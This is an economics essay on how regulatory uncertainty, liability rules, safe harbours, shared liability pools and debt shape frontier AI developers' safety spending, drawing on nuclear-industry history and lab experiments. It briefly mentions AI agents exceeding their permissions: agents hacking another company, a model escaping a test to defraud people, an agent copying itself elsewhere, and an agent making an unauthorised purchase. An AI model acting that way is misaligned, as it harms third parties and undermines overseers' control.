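A company may sensibly put off an investment that looks profitable today. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, explain that this can happen when the company can't get its money back, doesn't know what the investment will be worth, and can still invest later. By investing now, the company gives up the option to wait, which is the chance to invest later after learning more.

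Suppose a safety control costs $100 million. It is worth $180 million to the developer if a proposed rule passes and $40 million if the rule fails, and each outcome is equally likely. On average the control is worth $110 million, so buying it now earns an expected $10 million. If the developer instead waits for the vote and buys the control only if the rule passes, it has an even chance of gaining $80 million and otherwise spends nothing. Waiting is therefore worth an expected $40 million, minus any losses the developer suffers in the meantime from not having the control.

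The outcome is different if the control's value depends less on the rule:

| Value if the rule passes | Value if it fails | Gain from buying now | Gain from waiting, before losses | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180m | $40m | $10m | $40m | $30m |
| $150m | $70m | $10m | $25m | $15m |
| $110m | $110m | $10m | $10m | None |

The average value is $110 million in every row, so the rules are equally strict on average and differ only in how uncertain they are. If the developer would lose $20 million by waiting, it delays in the first row and buys at once in the other two. Uncertainty about the rules can therefore delay safety spending even if nobody expects them to get weaker. Studies of other industries generally find that companies invest less when policy is uncertain.

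The advantage of waiting comes entirely from avoiding a purchase the developer would regret. In the first row, waiting gives a 50% chance of avoiding a $60 million loss, which is worth $30 million on average. If lawmakers made the proposed rule harsher, so that the control would be worth $280 million if the rule passed, buying now would earn $60 million on average and waiting would earn $90 million, so the gap would still be $30 million. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) called this pattern the bad news principle.

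Threatening a tougher law may therefore do little to stop developers from delaying. Making the control useful even if the law does not pass works better. If ordinary liability and customer demand raised what the control is worth without the rule from $40 million to $80 million, the advantage of waiting would fall from $30 million to $10 million. Provided courts are more predictable than legislators, steady liability law can thus lead developers to spend sooner than they would if they faced only an unpredictable legislature.

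A developer's incentive to wait also depends on how much of the cost it can recover. If the rule fails, it can use computers bought for monitoring a model to train models or serve customers instead. If it could recover $70 million of its $100 million this way, the advantage of waiting would fall to $15 million. But it can't recover money spent on an outside audit or sales lost by holding back a release. Volatility should therefore discourage audits and delayed releases more than buying computers.

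The option to wait sometimes favours caution, because uncertainty discourages any step that is hard to reverse, and some of those steps are dangerous. For example, a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so if it might later become liable for what people do with them, it has a reason to hold off until the law is clearer.

### When waiting costs more

A developer that waits may pay more to comply later. It may have to rebuild a finished product, or compete with its rivals for a few qualified auditors. How much this matters depends on how much notice the government gives. When Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, it gave developers almost 18 months, until January 2028, to comply. A developer that had put off hiring an auditor until the law passed lost little. But on December 4, 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the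 SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A developer that had waited for that order had less than four weeks to hire one.

Moving early may also let a developer influence the standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for handling severe risks in 2023, two years before California required large developers to have one. This is consistent with early movers shaping the law, but lawmakers may instead have chosen a requirement that the industry would find cheap and hard to oppose. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the practices of leading firms to become a benchmark for others. A developer gains most from this if the benchmark suits its own systems and is expensive for rivals to meet, although lobbying may achieve the same result for less money.

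If a developer puts off a control until it sees what Congress will do, an accident in the meantime could also bring harsher rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, later cited the incident when they announced a bill on rogue AI agents, and WLRN describes more proposals that followed. The incident can't explain all of them, because Obernolte and Trahan had already published their draft in early June.

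These costs can be set against the advantage of waiting. The developer should buy now if

L + pK + aR > (1 − p)(C − V)

The left side is the cost of waiting. L is what the developer loses in the meantime, p is the chance that the rule passes, and K is the extra cost of complying late. The variable a is how much the delay raises the chance of an accident that triggers harsher rules, and R is what those rules would cost the developer. The right side is the benefit of waiting, which is the chance that the rule fails times the loss on a control that costs C but is then worth only V.

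Suppose the developer in the original example would have to wait a year for the vote and would lose $10 million while waiting. Complying late would cost an extra $20 million if the rule passed. The delay would also add two percentage points to the chance of an accident that led to $600 million in new regulatory costs. The expected cost of waiting would be $10 million + $10 million + $12 million = $32 million, slightly more than the $30 million advantage of waiting, so the developer should buy now. If the vote were only six months away, the interim losses and the added accident risk would halve. Waiting would then cost $21 million, so the developer should wait.

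Waiting therefore tends to be better when a decision on the rule is near, the control is nearly useless without the rule, and the law leaves plenty of time to comply. Buying now tends to be better when the debate could last for years, when the rule is likely to pass in some form, or when the control would pay for itself without the rule. If the rule in the example had a 90% chance of passing, the advantage of waiting would be only $6 million.

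By this test, a developer has little reason to put off publishing a safety framework or building a system for reporting incidents, since every likely version of the law requires them. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. A developer has much more reason to put off expensive preparations for a licensing system that may never exist, though these may include some of the measures that matter most for reducing catastrophic risk.

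Weak liability leads developers to spend too little on safety, and the option to wait makes the shortfall larger. If a year without a safety control costs the developer $10 million but the public $200 million, the developer may still wait.

### Weak rules that reduce safety

A rule that is certain to pass can still reduce safety if it is weak and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then decides how safe to make the system, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each improvement costs more than the last.

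In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². If the companies split the revenue evenly, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety required by law | Safety after developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
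| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, bringing the product's safety level to 0.50. A legal minimum of 0.49 is below that level, yet it makes the product slightly less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 even if the developer does no safety work, so it does none. The specialist does all of it, barely breaks even, and stops at the legal minimum.

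Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak legal minimum for the specialist will backfire. The effect is larger when the developer's share is bigger. It disappears once the minimum is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached on their own.

The bottom row shows that stricter rules for both companies can double safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies can't achieve this with a promise alone, because if the developer raised safety to 0.50, the specialist would make more money by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1.00, and the developer would end up worse off than with no deal. The law makes the specialist's promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

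The results depend heavily on the order of events. Because the companies divide the revenue before either does any safety work, the specialist can't demand better terms if the developer skimps on safety. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, the developer invests in safety first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so clients can pay less for a less safe system. Real contracts probably fall in between, since a business can renegotiate or switch to another AI model, though doing so may be expensive.

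The June 2026 draft would have blocked state rules on how companies build models while keeping state rules on how people use them. On its own, that would resemble the middle row, with legal duties falling mainly on the companies that use AI systems, and general-purpose developers might leave more of the safety work to their customers. The draft also contained federal safety duties for frontier developers, which could prevent this unless Congress dropped them or made them very weak.

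The economic model doesn't include catastrophes, and its companies invest in safety only because customers pay for it, so it is most relevant to everyday reliability. A specialist that adapts an AI model for medical screening can't do much to stop a stranger from using the same AI model to build a weapon. A developer that neglected this danger therefore couldn't rely on its customers to address it.

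### Approval in two stages

A developer may also think its model is safer than the public does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that even full liability fails to prevent risky releases in that case.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a model that might cause $20 billion in harm, and it could pay that much in damages. It puts the chance of harm at 1%, so it expects to pay $200 million and releases the model. The regulator puts the chance at 5%, which makes the expected harm $1 billion, more than the developer expects to earn. Liability for all the harm doesn't prevent this release, and it would have no effect on a developer that saw no risk at all.

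A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm it expects. In the example, a $1 billion charge would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that such charges work less well for controlling how widely a developer tests a model. An optimistic developer expects good test results and large profits afterwards, so it wants to test on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its charge by pretending to be more worried than it is.

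Under one proposal, the regulator controls the release directly, in two stages. If the risk seems low, the regulator approves the model at once. Otherwise, it allows a test and sets the maximum number of users. After the test, it approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The right size for the test depends on how much the regulator can learn from each extra user and how much harm that user's access might cause.

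In the model, this produces the best outcome for society even if the developer can't pay for all the harm it causes (the judgment-proof problem), because the regulator acts before the harm happens and doesn't need to collect damages. The regulator also doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

But the model takes society's risk estimate as the standard. If the developer's 1% estimate is closer to the truth than the regulator's 5%, the regulator will block a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that large companies may capture the regulator and that compliance costs could hold back innovation.

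A bigger problem for frontier AI is that the economic model assumes the regulator can undo the first stage and end the harm by withdrawing the system. That is realistic for a chatbot running on the developer's own servers, but not for published weights or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. If an AI system might do irreversible damage during a small public trial, the first stage would have to take place inside the company, with outside testers and no public access.

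Two-stage approval also shows how rules can change without being volatile. The developer doesn't know at the start whether it will be allowed to sell its model, but it knows the decision will depend on the test results, so it has a reason to invest in safety before the test. If the decision depended on the next election instead, safety work would improve its chances of approval much less, and it would have more reason to wait before investing.

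The MONITOR Act is the closest of the pending federal bills to this design because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that such a requirement would be effective only if the government agency in charge had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. It could reduce delay by giving developers a reason to buy a control now, whatever new rules the legislature passes. In the example, the control cost $100 million but was worth only $40 million if the rule failed. If buying it also earned legal protection worth $60 million, the control would be worth its full cost even if the rule failed, and the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

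In Ball's detailed version, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and to audit, every year, the developers that chose to join. Developers that passed would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by people who misused their models. They would still be liable if, for example, one of their own models escaped from a test and defrauded people. They would lose their immunity if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew their certificate.

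Ball's main reason is uncertainty. If courts set the rules, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will write the first standards, in whatever order cases reach them. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left some makers of vaccines and aircraft unable to afford or even find insurance. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

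Ball also argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a criminal's call. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI, because a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but a developer can train its model to refuse some dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. Ball's own list of safeguards for frontier developers includes watching for illicit requests. The question is whether auditors or courts would do more to make developers improve those safeguards.

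If the safe harbour saves the developer $60 million in expected damages, victims lose about $30 million in compensation, by Ball's figure. The developer also loses much of its legal incentive to take precautions against misuse beyond those the auditor checks. A safe harbour therefore improves safety only if the certified measures prevent more harm than the developer would have prevented under the threat of lawsuits.

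Private auditors may also compete for business by being lenient. Haykel raises this objection to California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have given certified developers a defence against some injury and property claims. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax auditor's licence, and every developer that auditor had certified would then lose protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid careless auditors. But it also means one company could lose its protection because of another's accident, which brings back some of the uncertainty the safe harbour was meant to remove. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of an auditor that most of the industry used.

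Haykel also worries that an audit could be out of date within weeks, and that California's attorney general might not have the expertise to notice. Developers with poor safety practices could decline to join. They would still face ordinary lawsuits, but those may do little to deter the judgment-proof ones. Even a skilled developer's own checks can miss a failure. OpenAI's Operator agent bought eggs without permission after OpenAI had cleared it for limited release.

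The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give consequences to a developer's other legal duties. It also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Supporters of private verification have still made progress in Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to submit to review by independent verifiers. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

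A narrower safe harbour might preserve more of liability's deterrent effect. Ball suggests limiting it to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Developers would still be liable for larger disasters, but these include the ones they are least able to pay for. The safe harbour would also shield developers in many of the small misuse cases in which Weil wants courts to charge them for near misses.

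Haykel suggests capping damages, or blocking only claims by people who have a contract with the developer. A cap would make a developer's worst case easier to predict but, like a smaller W in the accident model, could reduce spending on the largest risks. Blocking only customers' claims would probably weaken safety spending less, because bystanders could still sue. But it would also protect developers much less than Ball's version, since the victims of misuse are often bystanders.

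## Industry-wide shocks and shared losses

An accident at one developer can hurt all the others. Customers who can't tell which AI systems are safe may avoid them all, and legislators usually write rules for a whole industry. Investors may decide they misjudged the entire business and stop funding it. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's S-1 lists "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" among the possible effects of another developer's accident.

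Trout treats this shared reputation as a public good. Every developer benefits from it, including one that does nothing to protect it, so each has a reason to leave the expense to its competitors.

### The loss that falls on rivals

Suppose an accident would destroy $1 trillion of the AI industry's value, and the company at fault holds 30% of the industry. If every company lost in proportion to its size, the shareholders of the company at fault would lose $300 billion. A company that cared only about profit would ignore the other $700 billion.

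In the earlier accident model, the yearly chance of disaster started at 0.1% and halved with each $69 million of yearly safety spending. Leaving lawsuits aside, a company that stood to lose $300 billion would spend about $110 million a year on safety, while a single owner of the whole industry would spend $230 million. A developer with only 5% of the industry could cause as much damage as any other, but it would spend nothing, because its first dollar would reduce its shareholders' expected losses by only 50 cents.

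The company at fault would probably lose more than its proportional share, because some of its customers would switch to competitors. If $200 billion of its value moved to competitors, it would lose $500 billion and would spend about $161 million on safety. Some rivals might hardly suffer. In June 2026, after the US government had flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous, the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe argued that Amazon was losing the frontier race and so wouldn't be hurt much if the leader had a setback (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said that rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities. So one company may get most of the blame for a danger common to the industry.

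Developers have the strongest incentive to free-ride on each other's safety spending when the public can't tell careful developers from careless ones. Test results that customers trusted would weaken this incentive, although legislators might still regulate all developers.

Developers can release a dangerous system even if they all mean well. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse and thinks developers need some way to share information and police each other.

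### Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry built such a system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Nobody died, but utilities later cancelled several proposed plants and regulators tightened safety rules, according to *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*. The reaction to the 2011 Fukushima accident was much stronger, and nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years.

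Shareholders in other US utilities may not have lost much. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared weekly share returns in the 60 weeks before and after the accident. Shares in the plant's owner did far worse than expected from the wider market's returns, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for changes in the shares' riskiness. The effect on a group of 17 utilities with nuclear plants was negligible. Other researchers, using monthly returns, did find losses at nuclear utilities. Utilities' shareholders also had some protection that AI investors lack, because regulators considered investors' returns when they set electricity prices.

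The utilities nevertheless acted as if they depended on one another. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. By then, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, including staff from other utilities' plants. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5, and once a year it gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives privately and revealed all the grades. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown. Good grades also lowered a site's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance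 Limited, an insurer that the utilities owned together.

Peer pressure worked partly because a government regulator backed it. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy the inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down, an industry panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

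A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

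### The Price-Anderson pool

Nuclear operators also share liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they owe the public after an accident, and since 1975 it has made them cover part of each other's losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge.

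After a $10 billion accident, for example, the first layer would cover $500 million and every owner, including the one at fault, would owe $100 million per reactor. The pool therefore gives operators a financial reason to worry about each other's plants, but it does little to make a careless operator more careful.

A nuclear operator has other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys its own reactor. Four years after the Three Mile Island accident, the estimated cost of the cleanup was $975 million, and the plant's owner had warned that it might go bankrupt. Claims and legal costs for harm to the public eventually came to only about $71 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. An AI developer might lose much less of its own property. For example, if a criminal used its model to attack a power grid, the model and the developer's data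 centres would still work.

It is unclear whether the pool led the utilities to create INPO. The commentator Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made plant owners realise they were insuring each other. Trout points out that the pool had existed since 1975, yet the owners set up no effective system of mutual policing until after the accident. The timing fits Trout's account better. Claims from the accident never came close to reaching the shared layer, and the presidential commission on the accident had told the industry to police itself two months before INPO appeared. The utilities could have created INPO out of fear of regulation, even without the pool.

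### Whether the plants became safer

The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that serious safety events fell from almost 2.5 per nuclear plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. But these figures start six years after the accident, and there were no plants outside the new system for comparison.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, did have data from before the accident. They studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and measured the risk that each would end in an unplanned shutdown. Most such shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which strains the equipment and can lead to more serious problems. The average period of operation between shutdowns of any kind grew from 26 days before 1980 to 53 days after 1985. After adjusting for maintenance and the length of each period, they found that the risk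 fell mostly after 1985, and mainly at the plants with the worst records.

One would expect that pattern if inspectors concentrated on the weakest operators. However, alongside INPO's work, the NRC had increased its own inspections and kept several plants shut for years, and David and colleagues describe the safety campaign as led by the NRC. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, which force them to buy replacement electricity. The record supports mutual inspection combined with a strong regulator, but it can't show how well mutual inspection would have worked alone.

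### What is different about AI

Copying INPO would be easier for AI in one respect, because the industry has only a handful of frontier developers, but harder in others. Utilities mostly served separate territories, so one could help another without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The National Commission expected similar trouble in the oil industry, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do and guard it more closely.

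INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like. Nobody has decades of experience in running frontier AI systems safely, so inspectors might check whether a developer follows common practice even when it is inadequate. And the NRC could revoke a nuclear plant's licence, whereas US developers don't need a licence to train a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which developers discuss safety, could grow into something similar, but Trout thinks it is still very far from that. Competition law may also slow it down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (2025) discusses the risk that courts would treat safety agreements as illegal limits on output or improper exchanges of information. If developers jointly promised to delay their next models, for example, they might make the public safer, but they would also reduce competition among themselves.

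### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making developers pay for disasters that their rivals can't afford. It would work like this:

1. A court finds a developer liable for a catastrophe under ordinary law.
2. That developer pays as much as it can.
3. The other frontier developers pay the rest. Each one's share depends on how risky it is, which a formula estimates from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

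If the earlier developer, worth $200 billion, caused $1 trillion of harm, its rivals would owe the remaining $800 billion. Four rivals with equal shares would each owe $200 billion. A yearly inspection that cut the chance of disaster from 0.05% to 0.04% would save each rival $20 million a year in expected payments. If the inspection cost $50 million, no rival would pay for it alone, but all four would gain by sharing the cost. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, sharing tools that make models easier to control, and perhaps setting up a joint insurer, as many large US law firms have done.

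The developer that causes the accident has no new reason to take care. It already stood to lose everything it owned, so in the example it would still choose to spend $69 million a year on safety. Any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals, who need some power over it. INPO had that power over utilities because one that left the organization would probably have lost its insurance.

Friedman prefers to make rivals pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money, since making them pay sooner would encourage carelessness. If rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, the developer in the example would spend nothing on safety. But Friedman sees a case for exceptions, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might pass to a less careful owner, or its collapse might interrupt important safety research. One compromise would be to treat the rivals' payments as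 loans to the developer.

Careful companies would still pay for careless ones. The formula is supposed to reward safety, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so a large, cautious developer could owe far more than a reckless start-up. Adding audit results would make the formula fairer if auditors could tell which precautions worked.

Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive a challenge under competition law, but suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. A broad exemption could let developers fix prices or set standards that keep newcomers out. A narrower one could cover inspections and shared safety research but leave pricing under the usual rules.

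The scheme could also let one accident bankrupt several developers, since a rival worth $150 billion couldn't pay a $200 billion bill. The nuclear pool avoids this by limiting shared payments to about $25 million per reactor per year, though victims may then have to wait longer for their money.

Even a well-designed pool depends on courts finding someone liable. After a severe radiation release, nuclear operators must give up most of their legal defences. AI developers would keep theirs, and if they usually won in court, their rivals would rarely have to contribute to the pool. Trout adds that the nuclear pool charges its members only after an accident, which may be why it didn't lead them to police each other earlier. Trout would rather have developers pay premiums in advance to an insurer they own together.

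### Expected rescue

Developers have less reason to prevent a disaster if they expect the government to pay for part of it. Trout calls this charity hazard, and thinks it could arise in AI because the worst accidents would be large enough to require an emergency response, and because administrations of both US parties increasingly regard the industry as vital to security and the economy. The government could help with a bailout, cheap loans, government contracts or relief for the victims.

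Suppose the $200 billion developer expects a 40% chance that the government would save half its value after a catastrophe. Its expected loss falls from $200 billion to $160 billion, and its safety budget falls from $69 million to $47 million. If the government instead compensated the victims and let the shareholders lose everything, the developer would still spend $69 million. Rescuing its lenders could also do harm, because they would have less reason to check what they are financing.

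A government may also find it harder to refuse help when many companies are failing at once. Developers might then worry less about risks they all share, such as relying on the same flawed safety technique.

There is little evidence about how likely a government rescue is. Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible received limited government charity, although they did rely on the government's emergency services. Trout also notes that anyone who expects a harsh regulatory backlash should expect less of a rescue. But a government could do both, for example by banning the type of model that caused an accident and then lending its developer money to keep hospitals' AI systems running.

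### Debt and fixed commitments

Fixed computing costs like Anthropic's make a safety delay most dangerous for a company that is short of cash. Imagine a developer with these monthly finances:

| | Normal month | Delay halves revenue, fixed payments stay | Delay halves revenue and fixed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000m | $500m | $500m |
| Computing contracts and debt | $700m | $700m | $350m |
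| Costs that vary with sales | $200m | $100m | $100m |
| Profit or loss | $100m | −$300m | $50m |

In the middle column, the developer could survive four months of delay with $1.2 billion in the bank. If it could reduce its fixed payments as its revenue fell, it could wait as long as it needed.

Fixed payments matter less to a company with plenty of cash. It owes the same money whether it releases the model now or later, so it should compare only the sales it would lose by delaying with the harm it would prevent. The delay may even make safety research cheaper, because the research can use computers that the company has already paid for and that would otherwise sit idle.

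Debt can also encourage shareholders to take excessive risks. Suppose a developer owes $90 billion. If it holds back a risky model, it will be worth $100 billion, which leaves $10 billion for shareholders. If it releases the model, it is equally likely to be worth $140 billion or $40 billion. Its average value falls to $90 billion, but the shareholders' average payoff rises to $25 billion, because they keep the gains and the lenders take most of the losses. Without debt, the shareholders would prefer to hold the model back. Lenders can protect themselves by restricting what a borrower does, but they have no direct reason to prevent harm to outsiders that doesn't threaten repayment.

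The risk of bankruptcy can make a company more or less careful, depending on what is likely to cause the bankruptcy. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of an accident or because it earns too little. If accidents are the bigger threat, the owners may take more care than a fully solvent company would, since bankruptcy would cost them all their future profits. If weak profits are the bigger threat, they take less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take. AI start-ups that lose money quickly are probably closer to the second case.

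Trout cites research on airlines and on workplace safety that links low profit margins with less safe products or more injuries. This is consistent with the model, but struggling companies may simply have had less money for maintenance and training.

### When the market falls

A slump in AI investment would reduce both safety budgets and risky expansion, and it is hard to say which would shrink first. In the accident model, a developer whose value fell from $200 billion to $100 billion would cut its safety budget from $69 million to nothing, because it would have less to lose. That would double the yearly chance of disaster. But the slump might also stop the developer from raising money for its next model. If that model would have doubled the yearly chance of disaster, cancelling it would offset the loss of the safety budget.

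Contracts may determine which spending a developer cuts first. It can dismiss researchers or cancel an outside audit within weeks, but it may have committed to paying for computers for years. Once it has paid for them, it has a strong reason to keep training models. Research on rare catastrophes is especially vulnerable because it doesn't attract customers.

A slump also wouldn't affect all developers equally. Alphabet can fund AI from its other businesses, so a start-up that slowed down to save money could still face a rival that hadn't. The race would ease only if the richest developers cut back too.

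Frontier developers have not yet gone through a long funding shortage. Outsiders don't know how many computing contracts developers could cancel, or whether their boards would protect safety teams from cuts. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is too recent to settle these questions, because a company that has already raised its money can stick to its plans for months after its shares drop.

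## Experiments and past changes in liability law

Researchers have tested the economic models' predictions in laboratory experiments and against past changes in liability law. The best studies compare groups that differ only in the liability they face, which separates the effect of the law from everything else happening at the time.

### Players who can't pay for the harm

The judgment-proof model predicts that people take less care once the harm exceeds what they own. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) tested this on students at the University of Jena in Germany. Each student first earned 40 tokens by adding up numbers, so that they would think of the money as their own, and then played up to five rounds. Every round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and the player could pay one token to cut that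 chance to 1%.

Players who owed nothing for accidents still paid for safety 50% of the time. They paid 66% of the time under strict liability and 70% under negligence, and the difference between those two rates is small enough to be due to chance. A purely selfish player would have paid every time under either rule and never without liability. Liability therefore made players pay for safety more often, but the increase was only about a fifth of what pure selfishness would predict.

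The victim had 30 tokens in half the sessions, which the player could always repay, and 50 in the other half, which the player could never fully repay. This made almost no difference to how often players bought safety. Under strict liability, they bought it 68% of the time when they could fully repay the victim and 64% when they couldn't.

This experiment was a mild test of the judgment-proof problem, so it doesn't show that the problem is unimportant. Each token spent on safety cut the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth spending for anyone with at least 25 tokens to lose. The players who couldn't repay their victims in full had at least 35, so the theory predicted that they would buy safety too. With only 30 players in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points.

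Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, ran a much harsher test with 240 participants in Strasbourg. Pairs played a game modelled on two companies polluting the same river. In each of 20 rounds, each player chose a safety level from 0 to 23. If both chose zero, the harm was 500 units and each owed half. The table gives the results when a player who could pay also had to cover whatever their partner couldn't.

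| Starting money (richer player, poorer player) | Who can pay in theory | Predicted safety levels | Average over 20 rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 55 | Both | 10.7, 10.7 | 13.1, 9.0 | 12.4, 9.1 |
| 120, 20 | Richer player only | 19.6, 0 | 15.9, 3.1 | 15.6, 1.6 |
| 80, 20 | Neither | 0, 0 | 2.1, 0.6 | 0.1, 0 |

In the bottom row, safety collapsed. A player with 80 units loses everything whether the total harm is 500 or 300, so a modest effort to reduce it saves that player nothing. The richer players in these pairs chose an average safety level of 8.4 in the first round, then drifted towards zero as they gained experience. A frontier developer can't learn this through repeated catastrophes, but its lawyers and finance staff could do the same calculation in advance.

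The Strasbourg experiment is also relevant to Friedman's proposal to make developers pay for disasters that their rivals can't afford. Garcia and colleagues compared the rule in the table, which made the richer player cover a poor partner's debts, with one under which each player owed only half the harm. In theory, covering those debts should have raised the richer player's safety level from 16.1 to 19.6, but the observed average was 15.5 without the requirement and 15.9 with it. However, the players chose at the same time and couldn't inspect or punish each other, whereas Friedman expects shared liability to work mainly through pressure between developers.

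### Selfish players

Unlike profit-maximising companies, many of the students paid to protect a stranger even when nothing obliged them to. Angelova and colleagues asked players how selfish they were, on a scale from 0 to 6. Without liability, each extra point made a player about 16 percentage points less likely to buy safety, but with liability, selfishness made no clear difference. So liability seems to have worked mainly by making selfish players behave like the others, which is encouraging for anyone worried about developers that care only about profit. But the players rated themselves after the game, and some may have chosen a rating to match what they had just done.

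Law can also influence people through their sense of what is right. *Laws and Norms* describes an experiment in which some participants faced liability rules that were too weakly enforced to deter a selfish person. Overall, liability rules strengthened considerate behaviour, and strict liability appeared to do so more than negligence. This effect could influence the people who run real developers, though it wouldn't influence a company that cares only about profit.

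Experiments haven't established whether negligence or strict liability produces more care. Angelova and colleagues found no difference. In an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), which they discuss, players behaved steadily under negligence for 35 rounds, but under strict liability they began by taking too much care and ended by taking too little. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks US judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). He still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing and controls.

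### When the law changes who pays

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, which made them better able to pay for the harm they caused. Insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study what happened next. Small companies produced less and did much less environmental damage. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production, which may have cost society more than it was worth, stopped altogether.

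A hypothetical example shows why one rule could have all of these effects. Suppose a small driller with $200,000 in assets can earn $35,000 from a well that has a 5% chance of causing $1 million in damage. Precautions would cost $20,000 and cut the chance to 2%. Without insurance, the driller can lose only its $200,000, so it expects to lose $10,000 if it is careless. If it is careful, it expects to lose $4,000 and also spends $20,000 on precautions, for a total of $24,000, so it drills carelessly.

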